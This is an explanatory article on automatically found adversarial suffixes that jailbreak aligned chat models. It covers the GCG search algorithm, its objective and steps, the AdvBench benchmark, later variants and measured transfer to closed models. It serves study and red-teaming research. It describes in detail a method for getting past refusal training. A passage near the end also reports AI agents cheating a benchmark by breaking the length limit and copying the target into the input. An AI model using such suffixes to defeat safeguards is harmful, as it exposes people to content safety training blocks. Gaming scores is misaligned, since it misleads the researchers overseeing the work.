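# Universal and transferable adversarial attacks on aligned language models, and what they show about internal representations

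## What is an adversarial suffix, and what do "universal" and "transferable" mean?

Companies train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to follow instructions but refuse requests for harmful material. An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, often gibberish to a human reader, that a user adds to the end of such a request to make the model answer it anyway. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a computer search that reliably produced these strings. Some of the suffixes were universal, meaning that they worked on many requests, including ones not used in the search. Some were also transferable, meaning that they worked on models not used in the search.

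In this literature, an aligned language model is one that developers have trained, after its first general training, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Elsewhere in AI safety, "alignment" more broadly covers any effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. A jailbreak is any input that gets an aligned model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, for instance by telling ChatGPT that the user was a researcher who needed examples of what a chatbot should never say. An adversarial suffix is a jailbreak that a computer finds automatically.

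### Tokens, training and the chat template

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. They come from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. In symbols, it computes $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

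$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the text before it, including the answer's own opening words. A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, and a refusal usually begins with an apology. If the answer begins some other way, the model computes all the later probabilities from that different beginning. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model whose response opened with harmful text kept producing it without further interference. An attacker can therefore target the first few tokens and let the model generate the rest.

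Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but follows instructions poorly, and it reproduces the more toxic parts of its training text. Developers then apply instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Refusals come mostly from this later training.

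A chatbot never passes the user's message to the model by itself. The chat software wraps it in a template. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a developer has trained a model to refuse every question about baking. The full input then has these parts, in this order:

| Part | Who controls it | In the baking example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Standing instructions to be helpful and avoid baking |
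| Template tokens that open the user's turn | Chat software | Always the same |
| Request | User | A question about how to bake rye bread |
| Adversarial suffix | User | A short string that the search has chosen |
| Template tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's | Chat software | Always the same |

The model's answer starts right after the last row. A working suffix changes that answer from a refusal to a recipe. The user can type anything in the third and fourth rows but cannot change the fifth, so in a chat the suffix has to affect the answer despite the fixed tokens between them. Carlini and colleagues stressed this restriction because earlier automatic attacks had assumed that the attacker controlled the text right up to the model's first word.

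### Activations and directions

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in a mid-sized model. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

A layer updates the vector at each position in two steps. First, attention assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Then a small network processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Just before a chatbot begins its answer, the final position is the last template token.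 The request and the suffix can therefore affect the first word of the answer only through attention.

A vector of four thousand numbers is also a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and much research on language models is based on the idea that a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 1) scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (−1, 2) scores 1.0. If inputs about baking scored high along some direction and other inputs scored low, that direction would be a candidate for "baking". Researchers have proposed such a direction for refusal.

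An early argument for interpreting a network's activations by direction came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, that is, one coordinate of the network's activation vector. These images shared visible features, such as a particular stroke in a handwritten digit, but so did the images that scored highest along a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual units. They pointed to similar work on word vectors, where directions capture relations and analogies between words. But if almost any direction yields images with shared features, finding such images doesn't show that the network uses that direction. A better test is to shift the activation along the direction and see whether the output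 changes.

### Who can see what, and how to count a success

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made much the same distinction in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), though they counted knowledge of the training data as part of the white-box case. The distinction is now standard, and the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

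Transfer lets an attacker use full access to one model to attack another that they can only query. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google and used the replies to train a simple substitute. They then attacked the substitute with full access and submitted the resulting inputs to the original classifiers. Amazon's mislabelled 96% of them and Google's 89%. Work on suffixes takes the same approach, but uses open models instead of substitutes trained for the purpose. The model used to search for a suffix is called the source model, and the model the suffix is then tried on is called the target model.

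Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which it works. A word list, another model or a person can judge whether the attack worked, and success rates from different judges are hard to compare. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever a chosen rude word appeared anywhere in the output. Zou and colleagues ran one test in which the model had to produce an exact string, and another in which any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction counted, which sometimes required human judgement.

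Universality and transferability are both forms of generalisation, but a suffix can have one without the other. In the invented table below, a search has optimised four suffixes on the rye bread question, using model 1 as the source. Without a suffix, both models refuse every baking question.

| Suffix | Model 1: bread | Model 1: cake | Model 1: pie | Model 2: bread | Model 2: cake | Model 2: pie |
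|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | answers | answers | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| B | answers | refuses | refuses | answers | refuses | refuses |
| C | answers | answers | answers | answers | answers | answers |
| D | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Suffix A is universal but does not transfer, because its ASR is 100% on model 1 and zero on model 2. Suffix B transfers but is not universal, because it gets an answer to the bread question on both models but to no other question. C is both universal and transferable, and D is neither. B would satisfy someone who wants a single answer from a closed chatbot, but A is more interesting to a researcher who suspects a general weakness in model 1. Pooling all six cells gives A a rate of 50% and B a rate of 33%, but these rates don't show which suffix is universal and which transfers.

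The two terms sometimes overlap in the literature. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that certain image perturbations are called "universal" because of their "transferability across different images (as opposed to models)". Below, "universal" means that an attack works across requests, and "transferable" means that it works across models.

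Both properties are matters of degree. To measure universality, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, then tried it on 100 new requests. It worked on 88% of the training requests and 84% of the new ones. The small gap means that the suffix was not tied to the wording of the training requests. But the new requests came from the same collection, so the 84% measures success only on similar requests.

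### From images to text

The vocabulary of this field comes from image recognition. In the same 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. The changes were too slight for a person to notice, but AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled a varied set of altered pictures "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called such images adversarial examples, and the definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input $\tilde{x}$, at a very small distance $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$ from a real input $x$, for which the network gives the wrong output.

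Images altered to fool one network often fooled another, but the rate varied widely. In tests on handwritten digits, 87% carried over between two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting, but only 2% carried over from a linear classifier to a network with two hidden layers. Even 2% was more than chance, since larger random noise caused that network no errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) called this transfer across architectures and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples.

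Each of those perturbations belonged to one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2017, looked for a single perturbation $v$ that would work on most images at once. They set two conditions. The perturbation had to be small, $\|v\|_p \leq \xi$, and it had to change the label $\hat{k}$ of nearly every natural image $x$:

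$$\mathbb{P}\left(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\right) \geq 1-\delta$$

Here $\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which it may fail. Their algorithm went through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, the algorithm added the smallest change that would alter the label, then reduced the total to the permitted size if necessary. The resulting perturbations fooled six different networks on between 78% and 94% of images that the algorithm had never used.

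Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried each perturbation on the other five networks, producing a real version of the invented table above. The cross-network rates ranged from 39% to 74%. Perturbations that were about equally universal on their source networks did not always transfer equally well. The one computed for GoogLeNet fooled GoogLeNet on 79% of new images, but fooled no other network on more than 46%. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-19 on 78% and every other network on more than 53%.

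Text needed a different technique, because a letter can't be changed by a tiny amount. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to estimate which single character swap would most increase a classifier's error, without having to test every swap. Changing one letter in the word "mood" made the classifier move a news item about the Soweto township's hundredth birthday from "World" to "Science/Technology". Human readers' accuracy at sorting the altered items dropped by less than two percentage points.

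Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, joined this technique to the idea of universality. They defined a universal trigger as a sequence of tokens that produces a chosen prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. (NLP is natural language processing.) The search looks for the trigger $s$ with the lowest average loss over a set of $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

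$$\min_{s} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(s, x_i),\, y^{*}\big)$$

Here $f(s, x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$ with the trigger attached, and the loss $\ell$ is small when that output matches the attacker's choice, $y^{*}$. Three unrelated words, placed in front of positive film reviews, cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. The search needed white-box access, but the triggers also worked on other models in every task that Wallace and colleagues tried. For example, triggers found on a small version of the language model GPT-2 worked on a version about three times its size.

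Wallace and colleagues intended triggers for analyzing models as well as attacking them. A string that works on every input can't depend on the details of any one input, so it should reveal something general about how the model behaves. In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. The researchers traced this to a shortcut the models had learned from the training data, where "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the "contradiction" label. The method was less informative on a reading comprehension task, where word associations of this kind explained only part of the triggers' success, and the GPT-2 triggers made no sense to a reader.

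In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of search to find trigger tokens that would bring out what a model had learned in pretraining, rather than to attack it. For RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, the best string for judging film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and the blank. With this string and no change to its weights, RoBERTa judged 91% of reviews correctly, compared with 85% using a sensible sentence the researchers had written. So a nonsense string can draw out a real ability, and its oddness doesn't show that the model is malfunctioning. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search used to find adversarial suffixes, is closely related to AutoPrompt.

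### Why text held out until 2023

The main obstacle to earlier automatic jailbreaks was that tokens are discrete. An attacker can adjust a pixel value slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but can only replace a token with another token. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of that replacement, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens yields about $10^{45}$ different strings of length ten, too many to test. Attackers can avoid the problem by altering the vectors that represent the tokens, which Zou and colleagues found relatively trivial. But the altered vectors usually don't correspond to actual tokens, and public chatbots accept only text.

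In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two of the best existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training. The methods could choose thirty tokens of input and only had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

Such figures could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests with a guaranteed solution. For example, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama" after the word "Barack", but a few unusual openings make it produce a closing bracket instead. They used brute force to find openings that led to such rare outputs, then tested whether the two methods could find any opening with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of the tests and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA failed on more than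 two thirds of the tests. The searches were weak, so their failure against Vicuna was not evidence that the model was safe.

Some chat models also accept images, which they convert into vectors of the same kind as those for tokens. Carlini and colleagues optimised the pixels and got toxic output every time, on all four model versions they tested. Inputs that defeat the safety training therefore exist, at least as vectors. The team conjectured that ordinary text could defeat it too, and Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, confirmed this the following month.

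Zou and colleagues' method was only a modest change to AutoPrompt, so they wondered why nobody had found it earlier. They suspected the reason was habit, since earlier work on text had mostly tried to fool classifiers, and fooling a classifier with a string of nonsense proves very little.

### When any change to the input is allowed

An attack on a classifier counts only if the correct answer stays the same. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" doesn't count, because a sentiment classifier should then change its verdict. When Ebrahimi and colleagues moved from changing characters to replacing whole words, they required each substitute to be close in meaning and the same part of speech. Under those rules they could construct only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their triggers to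 keep the correct answer the same. So did Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, who looked for triggers that read like normal English. Image researchers had avoided the problem by keeping their changes invisible, but a reader can always see that a word is different.

Gilmer and colleagues had already questioned whether invisibility mattered to real attackers. They described a range of constraints on attackers, from allowing only changes that no human could detect to allowing any input at all, and argued that research on defences had concentrated on the strictest constraints without identifying any attacker who would have to obey them. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, can crop the picture crudely as long as the automatic filter misses the stream and viewers can still follow the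 fight. A person typing a suffix into a chatbot has even less need for stealth, because the attacker is the only human who sees the input. Stealth matters again when a third party plants text for somebody else's assistant to read.

Zou and colleagues call the setting of aligned chat models "substantially more clear-cut" than classification because, in theory, no change to the input should make the model produce harmful content. Any string that does so counts as a successful attack, however strange it looks. But a suffix could also cancel the request and ask for a joke instead, and the model would agree without producing anything harmful. To address this, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that make the model begin its answer by repeating the request.

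The attack's input is clearly defined, but its success is harder to judge. *Position* (2025), a position paper on adversarial machine learning, argues that the field's problems have become "less clearly defined" with language models, and harder to evaluate, because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, whereas a chatbot's reply can be partly harmful, or harmful in intent but useless in practice. Carlini and colleagues had this problem with their word list, which counted one reply as a success even though Vicuna swore at the user, said in the next sentence that it was joking, and politely offered to help.

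## How does the search find a suffix?

The search tests hundreds of thousands of strings, so it needs a score that software can compute quickly and that improves gradually as the string gets better. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model will begin its answer with a particular sentence. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary string, such as a row of exclamation marks, and replaces one token at a time to raise that probability.

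### The objective

The target sentence agrees to the request and restates it. For the rye bread question it would be "Sure, here is how to bake rye bread". If $x^{\star}$ stands for the $H$ tokens of this sentence and $x_{1:n}$ for the whole input, including the template and the suffix, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

The search looks for the suffix tokens that minimize this loss and changes nothing else in the input. A target probability of 2% gives a loss of 3.9, 67% gives 0.4, and 100% gives 0. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term per token, and one improbable token can account for most of it. If "Sure" has a probability of 1% and each of the nine tokens after it has 90%, the loss is about 5.6, and "Sure" contributes 4.6 of that.

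Zou and colleagues made the target restate the request because a target of "Sure" alone would also reward suffixes that cancel the request. Carlini and colleagues had found that one target token was often enough when they attacked through images, but images give the attacker far more freedom than text does. A complete answer, such as a full recipe, would also have been a poor target. Many different recipes would answer the question, and the model might assign a low probability to the chosen one even if it would readily produce another. A full answer also fits only one request, which rules out a universal suffix.

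The loss is only a proxy for the attacker's goal. A model that produces the target sentence usually goes on to comply, but it can still refuse, and a model can also comply after a different opening. Users who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already tried telling models to start with "Sure", with little success. GCG instead searches for a suffix that makes such an opening more likely, without an explicit instruction.

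### One step of the search

In principle, the search could test every possible replacement for each suffix token and keep the best. Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, and Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so each step would require about 640,000 runs of the model. GCG instead uses the gradient to narrow down which replacements to test.

The gradient needs something continuous to work on. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the model's table of token vectors picks out the right vector, so the rest of the computation depends smoothly on the list. One can then pretend that its entries may take any value and ask how the loss would respond to a small increase in each. The answer for position $i$ is a gradient $g_i$ with one entry per vocabulary token. The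 predicted effect of replacing the current token $v$ with another token $w$ is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_i[w] - g_i[v]$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced this estimate for swapping characters. The term $g_i[v]$ is the same for every replacement at a given position, so the tokens with the most negative entries are the ones with the largest predicted improvement. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce the estimates for all 640,000 swaps. Each step of GCG then goes as follows:

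1. Compute the gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Build a batch of $B$ candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current one by a single swap, at a random position, to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate, compute the exact loss, and adopt the candidate with the lowest.

The search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. Every token on the shortlist has the same chance of entering the batch, whatever its rank, and the search then chooses from the batch by exact loss alone.

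### A worked example

The reason for this division of labour shows up even in a tiny invented case. Take a suffix of two tokens and a vocabulary of four words, where each word's vector is a single number: moss is 0, lamp is 1, kite is 2 and drum is 4. The target is the sentence about rye bread. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers at the two positions, and suppose that the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = 0.4 + 1.5(a-1)^2 + 0.5(b-2)^2$$

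The search starts from "moss moss", where the loss is 3.9 and the target sentence has a probability of 2%. At that point the loss falls at a rate of 3 per unit of $a$ and 2 per unit of $b$. Multiplying each rate by the distance to the new word gives the predicted changes:

| Swap | Predicted change in loss | Actual new loss | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 to drum | −12 | 15.9 | almost 0% |
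| Position 2 to drum | −8 | 3.9 | 2% |
| Position 1 to kite | −6 | 3.9 | 2% |
| Position 2 to kite | −4 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Position 1 to lamp | −3 | 2.4 | 9% |
| Position 2 to lamp | −2 | 2.4 | 9% |

The swap predicted to be best is actually the worst of the six, and the best swap is fourth on the list. The gradient measures the slope at the current point, and the prediction assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the new word, but over a long jump it changes. Four of the six predicted losses are even below zero, which would mean a probability above 100%.

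With a shortlist of two words per position, GCG would test drum and kite in both places and choose kite in position 2. Putting lamp in position 1 would now cut the loss to 0.4, but lamp still ranks third there, so it isn't tested, and no word on the shortlist improves on the current loss of 1.9. The published algorithm adopts the best candidate in the batch even when it is no better than the current suffix, so it can move to "kite kite", where the loss is also 1.9. The slope at position 1 then reverses, lamp makes the shortlist, and choosing it raises the target's probability to 67%.

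### How good is the gradient's ranking?

In a real model, token vectors have thousands of dimensions and the loss is far more irregular. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap, because the gradient describes a tiny change and a swap replaces the whole token.

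Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how inaccurate the gradient's ranking is. They were using GCG for interpretability, to find text that strongly activates a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They took strings from earlier runs, generated new swaps from the gradient's shortlist, and recorded the rank of every swap that helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The gradient also undervalued some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

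That pattern fits GCG's design well. A search that always chose the top-ranked token would usually gain little, while testing a few hundred shortlisted tokens has a good chance of finding one of the rare large improvements. But this experiment had a different objective. Some of the directions respond to only one or two specific words, which are probably harder to find using gradients than a suffix that makes a model output "Sure".

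Cardoso and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on chance. Repeated runs from the same starting string often reached different activations, with a typical spread of 20% of the highest activation they had seen in ordinary text. A fluent starting string beat a random one in 62% of comparisons. Both results suggest that GCG often gets stuck in a local minimum, a string that no available single swap improves even though better strings exist. One failed run is therefore only weak evidence that no suffix exists.

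If the gradient only has to produce a rough shortlist, an approximation that takes less compute might be enough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gradient with a linear prediction from the model's activations, which avoids the backward pass. In a one-step attack that altered the token vectors directly and didn't test the result afterwards, the success rate on the open model Qwen3-4B was 12.6% with the true gradient and 6.8% with the predicted one. The paper also used the predictor in GCG, where errors should matter less because GCG still selects from the shortlist by exact loss.

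### The scale of a run

At each step, Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256 tokens for each of the 20 positions, giving 5,120 eligible swaps, and tested 512 of them. Over 500 steps, they tested 256,000 candidates, fewer than half the number of single-token swaps possible at any one step. Testing every possible swap at all 500 steps would have required 320 million tests.

Almost all of the computing time goes into testing candidates. Making the shortlist takes one forward and one backward pass, while testing the batch takes 512 forward passes. Probe Sampling, the speed-up that the 2024 paper proposes, therefore shortens the testing by using a much smaller model to help screen the candidates.

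### Many requests and several models

GCG finds a universal suffix by minimising the combined loss over many requests, as the search for universal triggers did, but each request has its own target sentence. It uses the sum of the gradients to shortlist candidates, then picks the one with the lowest total loss. Zou and colleagues scaled the gradients to a common length before adding them, so that a request with a very steep loss couldn't dominate the shortlist.

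The search starts with a single request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than optimising for every request from the start, probably because an arbitrary string is far from working on any request, so 25 gradients computed there would mostly point in different directions. A suffix that already works on a few requests is a better starting point for adding more.

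The same sum can include several models only if they share a tokenizer. Entry 500 of each gradient then refers to the same token, so the gradients can be added even when the models differ in size. Attacks on the token vectors themselves can't add gradients across models this way, because a vector from one model has no meaning in another. Zou and colleagues used the multi-model version to look for suffixes that would work on models outside the search.

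A universal run is expensive. With 25 requests in play, one step means 12,800 forward passes instead of 512.

Some of the suffixes were partly readable, even though the search started from an arbitrary string and did not favour real words. One contained, in effect, an instruction to repeat the first sentence and begin with "Sure", which is close to the search's objective. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such fragments were more common when the search used more requests and models, but many suffixes had no structure they could recognise.

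### AdvBench and the comparison with earlier methods

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test GCG. It contains 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, to test whether an attack can make a model output an exact string, and 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, to test whether it can make a model comply. The team wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to a language model without safety training and asked for ten more. The behaviours therefore resemble one another more than requests from real users would.

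The exact strings are the harder test of a search method, because a near miss scores nothing. Zou and colleagues ran GCG on both parts against AutoPrompt and two other methods, PEZ and GBDA. Every method had 20 tokens to choose and 500 steps to choose them in. The table gives success rates in per cent on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | Exact strings: Vicuna | Exact strings: Llama-2 | One suffix per behaviour: Vicuna | One suffix per behaviour: Llama-2 | One suffix for all, new behaviours: Vicuna | One suffix for all, new behaviours: Llama-2 |
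|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 95 | 45 | 98 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 99 | 56 | 98 | 84 |

The last two columns come from the universality test described earlier, with 25 training behaviours and 100 new ones.

Like GCG, Shin and colleagues' AutoPrompt uses the gradient to build a shortlist and then tests the candidates exactly. But AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and considers replacements only there, while GCG considers all positions at once. In the toy example, a search limited to position 1 with a shortlist of two would have found no improvement, even though position 2 offered a large one. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that considering all positions leaves the computational complexity the same.

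The settings may partly explain the gap between the two methods. Both used a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and a batch of 512. Taken literally, these settings let GCG draw from 5,120 different swaps at each step but AutoPrompt from at most 256, so much of AutoPrompt's batch would have been duplicates.

In the behaviours test on Vicuna, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG when it used the same new objective, an affirmative sentence that restates the request, and the same new procedure for handling many requests. Those two changes were enough on a weakly defended model. GCG's better search made a difference only on the exact strings and on Llama-2.

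On Llama-2, a suffix made for one behaviour worked 56% of the time, much less often than the shared suffix did even on new behaviours. This is surprising, because one would expect a tailor-made suffix to do better. The universal run's much greater computation could explain the difference, and so could summing over many requests, which may smooth out noise in the gradient.

PEZ and GBDA avoid discrete swaps altogether and adjust continuous numbers instead. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, designed PEZ for harmless purposes such as finding a short text that makes an image generator reproduce the content of a picture. For one picture, the eight tokens it found included "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main things in the scene. PEZ keeps a continuous vector $P$ for each position. At every step it finds the nearest real token vectors, $P' = \mathrm{Proj}(P)$, computes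 the gradient there, and applies the result to the continuous version:

$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma \, \nabla_{P'} \mathcal{L}(P')$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. One small adjustment rarely changes which token is nearest to $P$, but $P$ keeps its position between steps, so the adjustments add up until a different token is nearest. Earlier methods returned to a real token after each step and could stay stuck on it indefinitely.

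GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), optimises a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, that is 640,000 adjustable numbers. GBDA uses the Gumbel-softmax to draw samples that are almost one-hot but still let gradients pass through. After the optimisation, the attacker draws strings of tokens from these distributions.

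Neither method got the model to produce a single target string exactly, even though Zou and colleagues ran each from 16 random starting points and kept the best result. PEZ had worked well on pictures, where a roughly right text is still partly successful, but here the model has to produce one exact sequence. Both methods also rely on the gradient to find good tokens, whereas GCG and AutoPrompt compare hundreds of real strings at each step. Later continuous methods have caught up.

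### After GCG

*Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 methods derived from GCG. Some change how the search picks or tests swaps, some return to continuous numbers, and some don't use gradients.

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open chat models, placing the optimised tokens either before or after the request. GPT-4 judged the replies to 100 AdvBench requests. Putting the tokens first worked more often on Qwen2.5-7B (60% to 45%), while putting them last worked more often on Mistral-7B (94% to 71%). On the other three models the gap was eight points or less, too small to mean much with 100 requests. Neither position was consistently better, so an explanation of how suffixes work inside a model can't rely on the optimised tokens being the last thing the user types.

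Comparing search methods is difficult because each paper tends to tune its own method and run the others with default settings. *Claudini* addressed this with a common test, then had AI agents try to beat every existing method on it. The agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 earlier methods, including AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA and GCG. Over 100 rounds, they wrote search algorithms rather than suffixes, running each one and checking its score before trying again.

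The score came from a deliberately meaningless task, in which the search had to find an input that made a model output ten random tokens from its vocabulary. With an ordinary jailbreak target, a method can do well by exploiting special knowledge, such as knowing that the main difficulty is getting the model to say "Sure". That kind of knowledge doesn't help with random tokens, so the loss reflects only the quality of the search.

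As a comparison, the researchers gave the 25 best existing methods to Optuna, a standard program that tunes hyperparameters, the settings a person would otherwise choose by hand. Optuna had 100 trials for each method, 2,500 in all. These are the average losses on new random targets, where lower is better:

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 11.21 |
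| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 9.24 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned by Optuna | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Best earlier method, tuned by Optuna | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Agents' version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

GCG also beats AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on this quite different task. Without tuning, the continuous method PGD averaged 4.44, practically the same as GCG's 4.43. Tuning alone lowered GCG's score to 3.26, about level with the best untuned method, so many published improvements on GCG may be no larger than the gain from better settings.

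The agents' algorithm had the lowest average. It was far ahead on Qwen but no better than plain GCG on Llama-2, even though the agents had used Llama-2 during development. On other tasks, the agents' algorithms also outperformed earlier methods against models designed to resist or detect attacks.

The agents made most of their gains by combining parts of published methods and then adjusting the settings at length. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search out of a local minimum. With a library of earlier work, Claude reached a loss of 0.12 on the Qwen training targets. When it started from GCG alone and had to look for anything else on the internet, it got no lower than 2.12. The researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged originality, because an agent could only test an idea by running a complete attack.

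The agents also found ways to cheat. In one run, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for favorable random seeds and starting each search from the previous best answer. The training loss fell sharply, but results on new targets didn't improve. Within eight attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target itself into the starting string, because the input was longer than the random target. Language models readily repeat text in their input, so this shortcut lowered the loss on new targets to 0.04, below that of any genuine search. The researchers told the agent not to use this shortcut and left it out of the main comparison.

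## How well do suffixes carry over to other models?

In 2023, suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, though almost never on Claude 2. In later tests, transfer was much less reliable than those results suggested, especially to open models with more thorough safety training. The measured rate also depends heavily on how many attempts researchers count as one trial and how they judge the replies.

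### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for their transfer test. They found two by running the search on Vicuna models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between runs. For the third, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each search used 25 AdvBench behaviours, and they kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each search.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested its suffixes on 388 other behaviours, using models that had played no part in the search. The target model receives a suffix as ordinary text, so its tokenizer may split the suffix into different tokens from the ones the search chose. Suffixes often worked anyway, so their effect can't depend entirely on the exact tokens.

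There were two baselines: the request alone, and the request with an instruction to start the answer with "Sure, here's". These are the success rates on closed models, in per cent:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
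| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
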